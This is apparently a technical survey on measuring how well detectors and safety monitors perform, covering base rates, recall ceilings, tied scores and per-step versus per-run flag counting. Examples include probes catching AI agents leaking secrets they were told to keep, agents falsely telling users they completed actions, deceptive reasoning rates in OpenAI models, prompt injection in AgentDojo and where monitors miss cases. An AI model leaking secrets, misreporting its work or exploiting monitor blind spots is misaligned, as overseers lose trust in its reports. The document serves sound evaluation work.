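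That calculation assumes that each budget is fully used, which is doubtful. The pipeline's scores take few distinct values, so many sessions tie, and moving the threshold past a tied group flags the whole group at once. At the 10% budget, the pipeline flagged only 6.5% of clean test sessions, and in two repetitions with new agents and traffic it flagged 7.6% and 7.2%. Dividing the recall of 44% by 6.5% gives a lift of 6.8, not 4.4. Ties may also explain why recall did not rise between the 5% and 10% budgets. If both budgets led to the same or nearly the same threshold, reviewers got hardly any more sessions to read at 10%.

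Tied scores caused the opposite problem for the stricter threshold, above which the pipeline blocks payments. This threshold was meant to block 1% of clean sessions, but it blocked 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5% in the three runs. So many clean sessions had the highest possible score that the only threshold guaranteed to stay below 1% would have blocked nothing.

Marginal returns can also exceed average returns. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues used a 40% cut in US tax audits between tax years 2010 and 2014 to estimate the return on marginal audits. This return was higher than the average because revenue per audit hardly changed and economies of scale made additional audits cheaper. The pattern of falling returns therefore depends on reviewing the most productive cases first and on each review costing about the same.

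### A floor for each class of fraud

If the pipeline has no information about a class of fraud, it flags that class as often as clean traffic. The clean flag rate of 6.5% is therefore the random baseline for every class. Using the nominal 10% would set the baseline too high.

Eight of the twenty classes do no better than this floor. The table lists them along with velocity fraud, the next lowest class. The counts of flagged sessions are calculated from the published rates.

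| Class | Sessions | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom fee | 37 | 0 | 0% |
| Payee rotation | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| Overcharge | 36 | 1 | 3% |
| Purchase outside the agent's domain | 32 | 1 | 3% |
| Silent downgrade (control) | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| Payee substitution | 35 | 2 | 6% |
| Service laundering | 35 | 2 | 6% |
| Price discrimination | 34 | 2 | 6% |
| Velocity | 37 | 4 | 11% |

The control is a class of fraud that nothing in the benchmark can detect. The buyer pays full price but gets a cheaper version of the service, which leaves no trace in the data. A recall well above 6.5% on this class would have meant that the detector was picking up some unintended difference between the generated fraud and clean traffic. The detector flagged one of 25 sessions, which gives no sign of such a difference.

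Recall on velocity fraud is above the floor, but a detector flagging at random would flag at least four of 37 sessions 22% of the time. The samples are also too small to show that the other classes are undetectable, since two flags in 35 sessions are compatible with a true recall of up to 19%.

The pipeline caught all 28 cases of retry farming, in which a seller profits from repeated payments. The check that caught them also fired in 410 of the 411 sessions where an agent paid twice by accident, because it detects double payment but not intent.

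The floor also helps to compare two detectors that read the agents' stated reasoning. Across four classes of fraud, a set of hand-written patterns had an average recall of 20% with no false positives. A language model had a recall of 26% with a false positive rate of 13.3%, but on one class its recall was 5%, well below its floor. Srivastava and Paul conclude that choosing between the detectors requires a cost model. But adding a random 13.3% of the remaining sessions to the patterns' flags would give the same false positive rate as the language model and an expected recall of 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.133, or 31%. The language model's extra recall is therefore no more than random flagging would add. However, the reasoning texts include only 51 distinct strings, too few to rank the two detectors reliably.

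Because the classes differ so much, overall recall depends on their mix. Across the sessions in the class results, the detector flagged 248 of 646 frauds, a recall of 38%. The curve shows 44%, so the two results probably cover somewhat different sessions.

*Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in accounting, proposes a measure that a single large class cannot dominate. It divides the review budget equally among the types of anomaly and redistributes any places a small type cannot fill to the larger types. With 100 reviews and types of 10, 30, 200 and 400 anomalies, the four types get 10, 30, 30 and 30 places, and hits beyond a type's share do not count. A detector that found 100 anomalies of the largest type would reach the recall ceiling of 15.6%, but it would score only 25% on this measure if the four types had equal weight.

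### How separate budgets add up

A team with several detectors might give each its own 10% budget. Srivastava and Paul found that doing this with seven detectors led to a review rate of 47%. If the detectors made independent errors, the rate would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, so their false positives overlapped only a little. The rate would have been 10% if all seven had flagged the same sessions, and 70% if they had never overlapped.

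The recall expected from random flagging rises with the combined flag rate. Seven detectors with no information about a class would together catch about 47% of it, which could be mistaken for useful recall. To keep the combined rate at 10%, seven independent detectors could each flag only about 1.5% of clean sessions. Srivastava and Paul avoid this problem by setting one threshold on the combined score.

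### When a review costs more than the payment

The median payment in the real system was $0.007. Srivastava and Paul assume that a human review costs $1, about 143 times the median payment. Higher lift can't solve this problem, because even if the detector were always right, a $1 review would usually save less than a cent.

They estimate from the measured recall and false positive rate that running the pipeline costs 7.2 times the value of the payments it protects, or 1.3 times if a review costs $0.10. With $1 reviews, it costs about as much as it protects when the median payment is $0.05. For payments this small, they suggest reviewing an agent once enough evidence has accumulated against it.

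The estimate appears to count only reviews of the 118 clean sessions flagged, since total cost rises by $118 for every extra dollar per review. Reviewers would also have to read the roughly 780 flags on fraud and accidental losses, unless software handled some of them. At $1 each, reviewing all 894 flags would cost about 50 times the $18 of payments in the test.

### Bank customers at three base rates

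*JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the budget as a share of all customers, so the usual ceiling applies. Its system ranks bank customers by risk without training on labelled cases. Software first checks for warning signs from regulators' guidelines, such as a cash deposit of $10,000 or more. A language model called Jev then estimates the probability that the customer's occupation is high-risk and the probability that the customer is high-risk. The system multiplies the two to get the customer's score.

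Yang and colleagues tested it on synthetic bank data in which a bank had rated some customers a high money-laundering risk, and on real loans from two lenders, Home Credit and Lending Club. Their results include a row for a random ranking, which has 5% recall at a 5% budget on all three datasets, but no row for a perfect ranking, whose recall would differ greatly between the datasets. The recalls in the table come from their results, and the other figures follow from the formulas.

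| | Money laundering | Home Credit | Lending Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2.82% | 8.0% | 14.9% |
| Recall ceiling at 5% | 100% | 62.5% | 33.6% |
| Recall at 5%, random ranking | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Recall at 5%, count of warning signs | 37.7% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Recall at 5%, JevRisk | 49.3% | 10.6% | 10.4% |
| JevRisk's lift | 9.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| JevRisk's share of ceiling | 49% | 17% | 31% |
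| Share, corrected for chance | 47% | 10% | 19% |
| Recall at 10%, JevRisk | 71.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Marginal lift from 5% to 10% | 4.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Precision in the top 5% | 28% | 17% | 31% |
| Precision in the next 5% | 13% | 14% | 25% |

JevRisk has almost the same recall on the two loan datasets, but that recall is 17% of the attainable ceiling for Home Credit and 31% for Lending Club. Most of this gap comes from the base rate. JevRisk's AUROC is only slightly higher for Lending Club (0.651 compared with 0.628).

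The ceiling does not explain JevRisk's low recall on Lending Club. *PREF-Gate* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall of 33.0% at a 5% budget on YelpChi, a dataset of online reviews of which 14.5% are fraudulent. The ceiling there is 34.4%, so the detector reached 96% of it. Whether a loan will be repaid is probably harder to predict than whether a review is fake, but the comparison shows that three times JevRisk's recall is possible with a 5% budget and a base rate near 15%.

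The last rows show why readers need the base rate to interpret marginal lift. Extending review from 5% to 10% of customers has the highest marginal lift in the money-laundering data, but only 13% of the added reviews find a high-risk customer. The marginal lift is much lower for Lending Club, yet 25% of the added reviews find a bad loan. If each positive were worth the same, the extra reviewers should go to Lending Club.

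Yang and colleagues' conclusion that JevRisk matches or beats models trained on about a thousand labelled customers holds for AUROC but not for the top of the money-laundering ranking. When trained on 300 labelled customers, TabPFN, a model pretrained on tables of data, had a lower AUROC than JevRisk (0.905 against 0.923) but caught more of the high-risk customers at a 5% review budget (54.1% against 49.3%). With 1,000 labelled customers, its AUROC equalled JevRisk's and its recall rose to 63.6%. The labels were the bank's own ratings, so these recall figures measure agreement with the bank, not detection of confirmed money laundering.

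### Restoring the base rate in a balanced sample

Yang and colleagues scored only 2,000 high-risk customers and 2,000 others from each dataset. Recall at a fixed flag budget has to be adjusted for this balanced sampling, although AUROC does not. The top 5% of each sample is 200 customers, so the highest possible recall would be 10% for all three datasets.

They therefore count each of the other customers about 35 times for money laundering, 11 times for Home Credit and 5.7 times for Lending Club. In the money-laundering data, the 4,000 sampled customers then represent about 71,000, so the top 5% contains about 3,550. JevRisk places 986 of the 2,000 high-risk customers there. Only 74 sampled customers, each counted about 35 times, fill the remaining 2,560 or so places.

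One more low-risk customer near the top of the ranking would take up about 1% of the budget, so the 95% interval around the recall of 49.3% runs from 44.4% to 54.1%, even with 2,000 positives in the sample. Reweighting corrects the base rate but does not add variety among the low-risk customers.

Many customers have the same number of warning signs, so the 5% cutoff can fall inside a tied group. When it does, Yang and colleagues count the fraction of the group that fits, which gives the average result of breaking the ties at random. Every method then uses exactly the same budget, whereas ties in the payment pipeline left about a third of its budget unused.

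## Deception and data leaks by agents: flags per step and flags per run

A detector that checks every step of an agent's work has many chances to flag the same run. This raises both recall and false alarms, as it did when seven payment-fraud detectors each had their own budget. In this section's main case, the same set of flags has a lift of 11.5 counted by step and 1.2 counted by run. Base rate, budget and recall can be combined only if all three are measured per step or all three per run.

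### A probe for the call that leaks

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) puts two AI agents in a simulated workplace. One agent holds a secret, such as a password for releasing software, that its operator has told it never to share. The other asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds. Each reply or tool use by the first agent's model counts as one call. A call is positive if its output contains the exact secret. Scoring stops at the first leak, so a run has at most one positive call.

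The main model is Qwen3-32B. A linear probe reads its activations at the last token of each call's input, before the model starts its response. Raghav trained the probe on 152 runs, 66 of which leaked, and tested it on 89 others. The threshold was set on control runs, in which the second agent never asks for the secret, and 5% of the calls in those runs scored above it.

In the 89 test runs, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, a recall of 82%. It flagged 129 calls, so 24% of its flags were real leaks. The table also counts whole runs, where a run is flagged if the probe flagged any call up to the leak. The last two columns use a stricter threshold, which Raghav chose to flag about one in twenty runs without a leak. The counts are Raghav's, and the other rows are calculated from them.

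| | Calls | Runs | Calls, strict | Runs, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, N | 1,825 | 89 | 1,825 | 89 |
| Leaking, H | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Flagged, K | 129 | 63 | 13 | 12 |
| Leaking and flagged, h | 31 | 33 | 8 | 10 |
| Base rate | 2.1% | 42.7% | 2.1% | 42.7% |
| Flag budget | 7.1% | 70.8% | 0.7% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 82% | 87% | 21% | 26% |
| Precision | 24% | 52% | 62% | 83% |
| Recall ceiling | 100% | 100% | 34% | 32% |
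| Lift | 11.5 | 1.2 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Maximum lift | 14.1 | 1.4 | 48 | 2.3 |
| Share of ceiling, corrected for chance | 80% | 55% | 61% | 71% |

At the first threshold, recall is almost the same by call and by run. Counting by run adds two detections, both in runs where the probe missed the leak but had flagged an earlier call. The flag budget is ten times as large by run, though, because the 129 flagged calls were spread across 63 of the 89 runs.

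Counting runs can also hide the difference between a good detector and a poor one. Raghav compared the probe with Jev, a commercial language model that read the same conversations without training on leaks. With 126 flags, Jev caught only 26% of leaking calls, a lift of 3.8. But it flagged 74% of leaking runs, not far below the probe's 87%, and its lift per run was 1.1. In 18 of the 28 leaking runs that Jev flagged, it flagged only calls made before the leak. An early flag prevents the leak if it stops the agent, but a reviewer who reads only the flagged call finds nothing wrong.

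The probe's advantage over Jev comes mostly from training on labelled calls. A simple classifier trained on the words of the latest message had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for the probe.

### How flags add up over a run

If each call has an independent probability f of a false flag, a run of n calls has at least one false flag with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

The runs in which the agent never leaked had a median of 23 scored calls. At a flag rate of 5% per call, the formula gives a 69% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95²³). The probe flagged 30 of the 51 runs, or 59%.

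*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits on a run's chance of at least one flag that don't assume the flags are independent. The chance is at least f, which it equals if all the flags fall in the same few runs. It is at most nf or 1, whichever is smaller, and it reaches nf if no run gets two flags. For 23 calls at 5%, the chance could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

Raghav attributes the lower figure to clustering, where some runs get several flags. The probe flagged 5.5% of calls in these runs, a rate at which the formula predicts a flag in 73% of runs. The observed 59% matches what about 16 independent calls per run would produce. The scenario is one source of clustering. In non-leaking runs, the probe flagged 1.9% of calls when the secret was a reserve price and 14.3% when it was an integration code. With 23 independent calls per run, those rates would put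 at least one flag in 36% and 97% of runs. The control runs show no clear clustering. The probe flagged 3.7% of their calls and at least one call in 12 of the 19 runs (63%), compared with about 58% expected if calls were independent.

Run length also affects how often a run is flagged. Leaking runs averaged 11 scored calls, because scoring stops at the leak, while harmless runs averaged 28. A detector that flagged 7.1% of calls at random would flag at least one call in about 55% of runs with 11 calls and 87% of runs with 28, so it would flag leaking runs less often than harmless ones. The lift of 1.2 compares the probe with drawing 63 whole runs at random, which is a harder baseline to beat than flagging calls at random.

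### Reviewing a call or stopping the run

Raghav argues that the right unit depends on what a flag does. If a flag sends one call to a reviewer, the unit is the call. Reviewers would read about 4 flagged calls for each leak they found, compared with 48 if they chose calls at random. If any flag stops the agent, the unit is the run, and the same threshold would stop most of the harmless runs.

This would be worse at a lower base rate, which is likely outside an experiment designed to provoke leaks. If only 1% of runs leaked, and the recall and false positive rate per run stayed the same, only about one stop in 68 would prevent a leak. The strict threshold would improve that to one in 16 but miss about three quarters of the leaking runs.

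Even that estimate is optimistic, because Raghav chose the strict threshold on the test runs to show the trade-off. Recall at that threshold was 26%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 58%. A threshold set on the training runs flagged 29% of non-leaking test runs instead of about 5%. Requiring a second detector to agree did not help, since the best pairing caught 9 leaking runs and the probe alone caught 10. The false-alarm figures also exclude permitted disclosures. In further tests, the probe flagged at least 97% of the permitted disclosures made directly after the agent had read the secret.

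Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that counts flags both per step and per run. Claude Code is a coding agent, and a classifier checks its riskier actions before they run. The classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, but after a single block the agent only has to retry with a different approach. The session stops only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

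In a hypothetical session with 200 checked actions and independent errors, the chance of at least one false block is 55%, and the chance of three false blocks in a row is about 1 in 80,000. The second chance is probably higher in practice, because an agent's next attempt is likely to resemble the one just blocked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, but it does not separate correct blocks from false ones.

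### Setting the threshold on whole runs

A developer who wants to stop at most 5% of harmless runs can, like Naagarajan and Streif, score each harmless run by its highest-scoring step and choose a threshold that 5% of those scores exceed. This method does not need the independence formula, and it accounts for clustering and run length automatically, as long as future runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *E-valuator* (2025) also sets a threshold on maximum scores, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) counts one false alarm per sequence, however many steps exceed the threshold.

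The drawback is that each run supplies only one score, however many steps it has. Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless runs to be 95% confident that a threshold flags no more than 5% of such runs. The highest threshold the data can supply is the highest score among those runs. With 59 runs, the chance that even this threshold flags more than 5% of harmless runs is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. For a 10% limit, the minimum is 29 runs. One of Gao's datasets had only 23 independent groups of harmless runs, too few to certify a threshold for either limit.

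### Recall per run beside false positives per turn

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report recall and false positives in different units in *AgentDecept*. Their benchmark gives agents everyday tasks involving email, shopping and payments, then compares what the agent tells the user with a record of what it did. A language model labels a run positive for falsification if the agent makes an explicit claim that the record contradicts and never corrects it. For example, one agent reported deleting emails when it had deleted none.

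Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read the text of the runs. The probe scores every token the agent wrote, and the highest score is the run's score. On 332 runs by Gemini models, 37 of them positive, its AUROC was 0.979. It caught 18.9% of positive runs at a false positive rate of 1%, 56.8% at 2% and 100% at 5%. But the false positive rate is the share of neutral turns flagged, where a turn is one step of a run.

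A positive run counts as caught if any of its turns exceeds the threshold, and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. A detector that flagged 2% of turns at random would therefore catch 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or 28%, of the positive runs. That is the chance result to compare with 56.8%. Dividing 56.8% by 2% overstates the likelihood ratio because it compares a rate per run with a rate per turn.

Calculating lift requires converting the false positive rate to a per-run rate. The conversion in the table assumes that every run has exactly 16 turns, the neutral turns are typical of the 295 negative runs, and flags are independent.

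| False positive rate per turn | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall per run | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| False positive rate per run | 14.9% | 27.6% | 56.0% |
| Positive runs flagged | 7 | 21 | 37 |
| Negative runs flagged | 44 | 81 | 165 |
| Flag budget | 15% | 31% | 61% |
| Lift | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Maximum lift | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

On these assumptions, the probe is barely useful at the strictest threshold. But the AUROC is too high for all the assumptions to hold, provided that it compares the scores of whole runs, as the reported counts suggest. At the 1% threshold, 81% of the positive runs score too low to be flagged. If 14.9% of negative runs scored above that threshold, each of those positives would rank below at least 14.9% of the negatives, and the AUROC could be no higher than 1 − 0.81 × 0.149, or about 0.88.

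The same reasoning limits how many negative runs the probe could have flagged. At the 2% threshold, the probe missed 43.2% of the positives, so it can have flagged at most 0.021/0.432 of the negatives, or 14 runs. If it flagged 2% of the turns in the negative runs and all runs were equally long, it must have flagged at least 6 of those runs. The lift would then be between 5.4 and 7.0, three to four times the figure in the table, and the precision between 60% and 78%.

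Either the flags were concentrated in very few runs, or the neutral turns were not typical of the negative runs. Counting the flagged negative runs at each threshold would make the conversion unnecessary.

### High AUROC with low recall

A detector can have both an AUROC of 0.979 and a recall of 18.9%, even when both use the same unit. AUROC weights all false positive rates equally, so recall at rates below 1% has little effect on it. A detector could catch nothing until its false positive rate reached 2.1%, catch everything from there on, and still have an AUROC of 0.979.

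A detector with a lower AUROC can also have much higher recall at a strict threshold. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced an earlier probe for deceptive answers. The probe had an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 86.7% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate, with the threshold set on 1,000 ordinary answers.

Gao gives a more extreme example from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in a tool's output tries to redirect an agent. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts at a task. But the thresholds applied to cases, each a set of ten attempts at the same task. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of cases based on their safe attempts alone, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. At the 10% threshold, it caught 4. Neither threshold produced a false alarm in the 75 cases with safe attempts, so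 both were probably stricter than intended. Another probe's 10% threshold was looser than intended, flagging 19% of those cases.

Training a probe for the false positive rates its users can accept may help, but Gao's results are mixed. For a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request, training for false positive rates up to 10% lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the 10% threshold, recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and the measured false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Training for a 5% limit instead lowered recall at the 5% threshold from 71.9% to 57.4%.

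## Policy-violating content on a platform: recall when the base rate must be estimated

Researchers tested most of the detectors in the previous sections on data whose positives they had already counted. In live traffic nobody knows H, the number of positives, because finding out would mean checking every item. Recall, lift and the recall ceiling all depend on H, so they too must be estimated. The image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the base rate for several of its content policies every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how the platform uses a detector's scores to make that estimate more precise without biasing it.

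### Why flags do not reveal the base rate

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 100,000 items and reviewers confirm that 200 of those violate policy. Precision is then 20% and the flag budget is 1%, so recall times the base rate is 0.2% (since Rπ = Pb). Recall could be 100% with a base rate of 0.2%, or 10% with a base rate of 2%. The 200 confirmed violations show only that the base rate is at least 0.2%.

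Reports from people cannot replace a count of violations. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says that the monitor of its internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. But employees can report only what they notice, and the monitor may do worse on subtler cases. The roughly 1,000 conversations that set off moderate alerts cannot serve as a count of misbehaviour either, because many came from staff who were deliberately provoking the agents. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the measured base rate and confirmed user reports.

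### What a random sample can establish

Suppose reviewers also label a separate random sample of 1,000 items and find 5 positives. The estimated base rate is 0.5%, or 500 positives among the 100,000 items. The detector caught 200 of them, so its estimated recall is 40% and its lift is 40.

With only five positives, the 95% interval for the base rate is wide. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, puts it at 0.21% to 1.17%, so the recall could be anywhere from 17% to 94%. The table compares this sample with three alternatives, each assumed to find about as many positives as expected.

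| Sample | Positives found | Base rate | Recall | Lift | Recall ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of all items | 5 | 0.21–1.17% | 17–94% | 17–94 | 86–100% |
| 1,000 of the unflagged items | 3 | 0.30–1.07% | 19–66% | 19–66 | 94–100% |
| 10,000 of all items | 50 | 0.38–0.66% | 30–53% | 30–53 | 100% |
| 10,000 of the unflagged items | 30 | 0.41–0.62% | 32–49% | 32–49 | 100% |

The ceiling is uncertain in the first row because the interval for the base rate includes the flag budget of 1%. At the upper end of the interval, there would be 1,165 positives for 1,000 flags, so even a perfect detector would miss some. The share of the ceiling could be anywhere from 20% to 94%. It cannot be lower than 20% because h/min(K, H) is never less than the precision, h/K.

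Sampling only unflagged items helps because reviewers have already counted the positives among the flagged items. They only need to estimate how many positives the detector missed, and the total can't be lower than the 200 already confirmed.

Calculating precision requires labels for the flagged items but not the base rate. Comparing two detectors with the same budget on the same traffic also requires only these labels. If the first detector's 1,000 flags contained 200 positives and the second's contained 250, the second's recall and lift would be 1.25 times those of the first, whatever the base rate.

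The width of the interval depends mainly on how many positives the sample contains. Estimating a base rate of 0.5% to within a tenth of its value would require about 380 positives in a random sample from a large stream of traffic, and therefore about 76,000 labels.

### Sampling by score and weighting the results

Pinterest finds more positives per label by sampling items with high risk scores more often. It measures the base rate as the share of views that go to violating content, so a violating image with a million views counts a million times as much as one with a single view. A detector's recall has to be measured in views too, because a detector that catches half of the violating images may catch far more or less than half of the views those images receive.

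For each item j, let C be its number of views that day and s its risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The item's sampling weight is

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε),

and its chance of selection in any one draw is w divided by the sum of all the weights. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect the selection. Pinterest normally sets both to 1, which makes the weight roughly views times score. The small constant ε ensures that even an item with a very low score can enter the sample. Items without a score receive a typical one, such as the day's median.

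A sample chosen this way contains too many violations. To correct for this, Pinterest divides each sampled item's views by its selection probability p. With Y equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated base rate is

sum of (C × Y/p) / sum of (C/p).

At the usual settings, the views cancel and each sampled item's weight is inversely proportional to its score. An item with ten times another's score is ten times as likely to be sampled per view, but gets a tenth of the weight.

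In the worked example, suppose all items have equal views, the flagged items all score 0.5 and the others all score 0.05. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 92 flagged items with 18 positives, and about 908 others with 3 positives. The raw share of positives is 2.1%, about four times the true base rate. Flagged items are ten times as likely to be sampled, so each should count as a tenth of an item. This gives about 4.6 positives out of 917, which matches the true base rate of 0.5%.

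The sample contains four times as many positives as a random one, but the interval around the base rate is only about 16% narrower. Finding more of the positives that the detector already catches does little to show how many it misses. The detector missed 60% of the positives, and the sample still contains only about three of these missed positives.

The gain is larger when the score separates the classes better. In a simulation with 300,000 items and a base rate of 0.5%, Dobi and colleagues compared sampling by views alone with sampling by views and score. Adding the score raised the share of positives in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by about 46%. Sampling by views alone would need about 3.4 times as many labels to produce an interval that narrow.

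In a year of daily use at Pinterest, the share of positives in the sample was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high for three policy areas as with sampling by views alone. These lifts alone don't show how much more precise the estimates became. When γ was raised to 4 in the simulation, positives made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 and about 1.6 times as wide as without any scores. Low-scoring items rarely entered the sample, and the few that did had very large weights.

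An outdated score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. In a simulation where the score became much worse at separating the classes, the interval widened by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

Pinterest keeps its base rates confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the recall or ceiling of its detectors. For one policy area, Pinterest labels 50,000 items a day and can typically detect a 6% relative change in the base rate from one week to the next. Under Dobi and colleagues' planning formula, that corresponds to a daily interval of about ±8% of the base rate. With that precision, the 40% recall in the worked example would have an interval of about 37% to 43%.

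### Choosing how many labels each score range gets

A simpler design divides items into groups by score, draws a random sample from each and weights the results by group size. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend starting with sample sizes proportional to group size. They tested this on human judgments of language models' answers, where neither outcome was rare.

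When positives are rare, sampling score groups in proportion to their sizes is barely more precise than random sampling. Suppose the detector in the worked example missed 300 positives, of which 240 are among the 9,000 unflagged items with the highest scores and 60 are among the other 90,000. With 1,000 random labels from the unflagged items, the standard error of the estimated number missed is about 172. Dividing the labels between the two groups in proportion to their sizes lowers it only to 170. Giving each group 500 labels lowers it to 122, about the same precision as 2,000 random labels.

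Sampling score groups at different rates can also increase the error. Liu and colleagues found that this happened when human judgments varied among items with confident scores. If 240 of the missed positives were instead in the low-scoring group, giving each group 500 labels would raise the standard error to 210, which is higher than it would be if the sampling ignored the scores.

### When a language model labels the sample

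Having people label tens of thousands of items a day would be too slow and expensive, so Pinterest labels them with a language model that also accepts images. The model receives the item and an expert-reviewed description of the policy, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. Before Pinterest adopts a new measure, it compares the model's labels with expert labels and with the majority vote of three human reviewers. After that, people check a random subset of each day's sample. Dobi and colleagues say this costs less than a tenth as much as human review.

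The model's false positives matter most when violations are rare. If the true base rate is 0.1% and the model has a recall r of 90% and a false positive rate f of 0.1%, the measured base rate is 0.19%, and about half of the apparent violations are false. If people confirm a detector's flags but a language model estimates the base rate, an error of this size nearly halves the detector's measured recall.

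Pinterest can apply the correction that Lee and colleagues use for language model judges, (measured rate − f)/(r − f). Its rule of thumb is to do so once f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the worked example, if the model had r = 90% and f = 0.1%, the correction would lower the estimated base rate from 0.5% to 0.44% and raise the estimated recall from 40% to 45%. If f were 0.4%, the corrected base rate would be 0.11%, which is impossible because the 200 confirmed flags already make up 0.2% of all items. That result would mean that f was actually lower or that the random sample contained unusually few positives.

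Measuring a false positive rate as low as 0.1% takes thousands of labelled harmless items, and those items must resemble the platform's traffic. Dobi and colleagues warn that a test set chosen for convenience can give the wrong error rates if the model makes more mistakes on widely viewed or high-risk content, so they check the model on items from the same weighted sample.

### Working backwards from the flag rate

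If a detector's recall is already known, its flags can provide an estimate of the base rate. Solving Rπ = Pb for π gives

π = b × P/R.

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use this formula to estimate how often users trick a language model into giving unsafe answers. Attacks are so rare in their simulated user populations that measuring the flag rate b directly would take millions of samples, so they estimate it in steps. They estimate the share of cases above a low threshold, generate new cases above that threshold, and estimate what share of those exceed a higher one. Multiplying the shares gives the flag rate, so four steps with a share of 10% each give 1 in 10,000. They then multiply the flag rate by P/R, measured once on labelled data.

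The formula is exact if precision and recall are the same in the labelled data and the new traffic. But precision normally changes with the base rate, as the agent failures showed. The table shows the result in the worked example if recall stays at 40%, the false positive rate stays at 0.80%, and the analyst keeps using the original P/R of 0.5.

| True base rate | Flag rate | Estimate from b × P/R |
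|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 0.42% |
| 0.5% | 1.00% | 0.50% |
| 1% | 1.20% | 0.60% |
| 5% | 2.76% | 1.38% |

When the true base rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the estimate rises by only a fifth, because most flags are false positives and their number barely changes. Wang and colleagues say their assumption holds when harmless cases score far below the threshold. There would then be almost no false positives, and precision would be close to 100% at any base rate. They also calculate that if 0.1% of users are attackers, the estimate doubles when harmless users cross the threshold at only a thousandth of the attackers' rate.

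In the main test, the average error was 2.6%, although the reference rates had intervals of about ±28%. Each reference rate was the success rate among attacks multiplied by an assumed share of attackers, so the test does not establish how well the method works on real traffic. With a different style of attack and the old P/R, the estimate was 42% too low. Measuring P and R again reduced the error to 2.9%.

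Another option is to assume that recall and the false positive rate stay fixed, which gives π = (b − F)/(R − F). This recovers the true base rate in every row of the table, but it is sensitive to F. If the false positive rate rose from 0.80% to 0.90% while the base rate stayed at 0.5%, the estimate would be 0.74%.

Figures from OpenAI's documentation of GPT-5, reported by the US think tank AEI, show how much the choice of formula can matter. A monitor found deceptive reasoning in 4.8% of responses by the older model o3 and 2.1% of those by GPT-5-thinking. The monitor's precision was 81% and its recall was 84%. If the 4.8% and 2.1% are raw flag rates, the first formula gives base rates of 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for GPT-5-thinking. If the 81% applies to o3's responses and the false positive rate was the same for both models, the second formula gives a base rate of 1.4% for GPT-5-thinking, and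 the monitor's precision on that model would be about 55%.

Both formulas use a detector's recall as an input, so they can't be used to measure it. Measuring recall requires searching for positives among the items the detector did not flag.

### Measured base rates for AI misbehaviour

The most direct way to measure a base rate is to label a random sample of real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations uniformly and had a language model grade the final response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their data cover about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. GPT-5.4 showed one kind, calculator hacking (using its search tool as if it were a calculator), in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 responses would contain no example about 70% of the time.

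Before looking at the measured rates, Williams and colleagues forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 by having the new model answer earlier users' messages. Anyone who used that forecast as the base rate would have overestimated a detector's recall by a factor of 21. The measured rates exclude business accounts, programming tools, conversations with attached files and users who do not share their data, so they may not apply to those uses.

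Outsiders can run a similar test on public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had OpenAI's models answer about 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. A sample that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003%. The predicted rates were typically within a factor of three of those in production, but errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents. Even a threefold error in the base rate could make a true recall of 30% appear as 10% or 90%.

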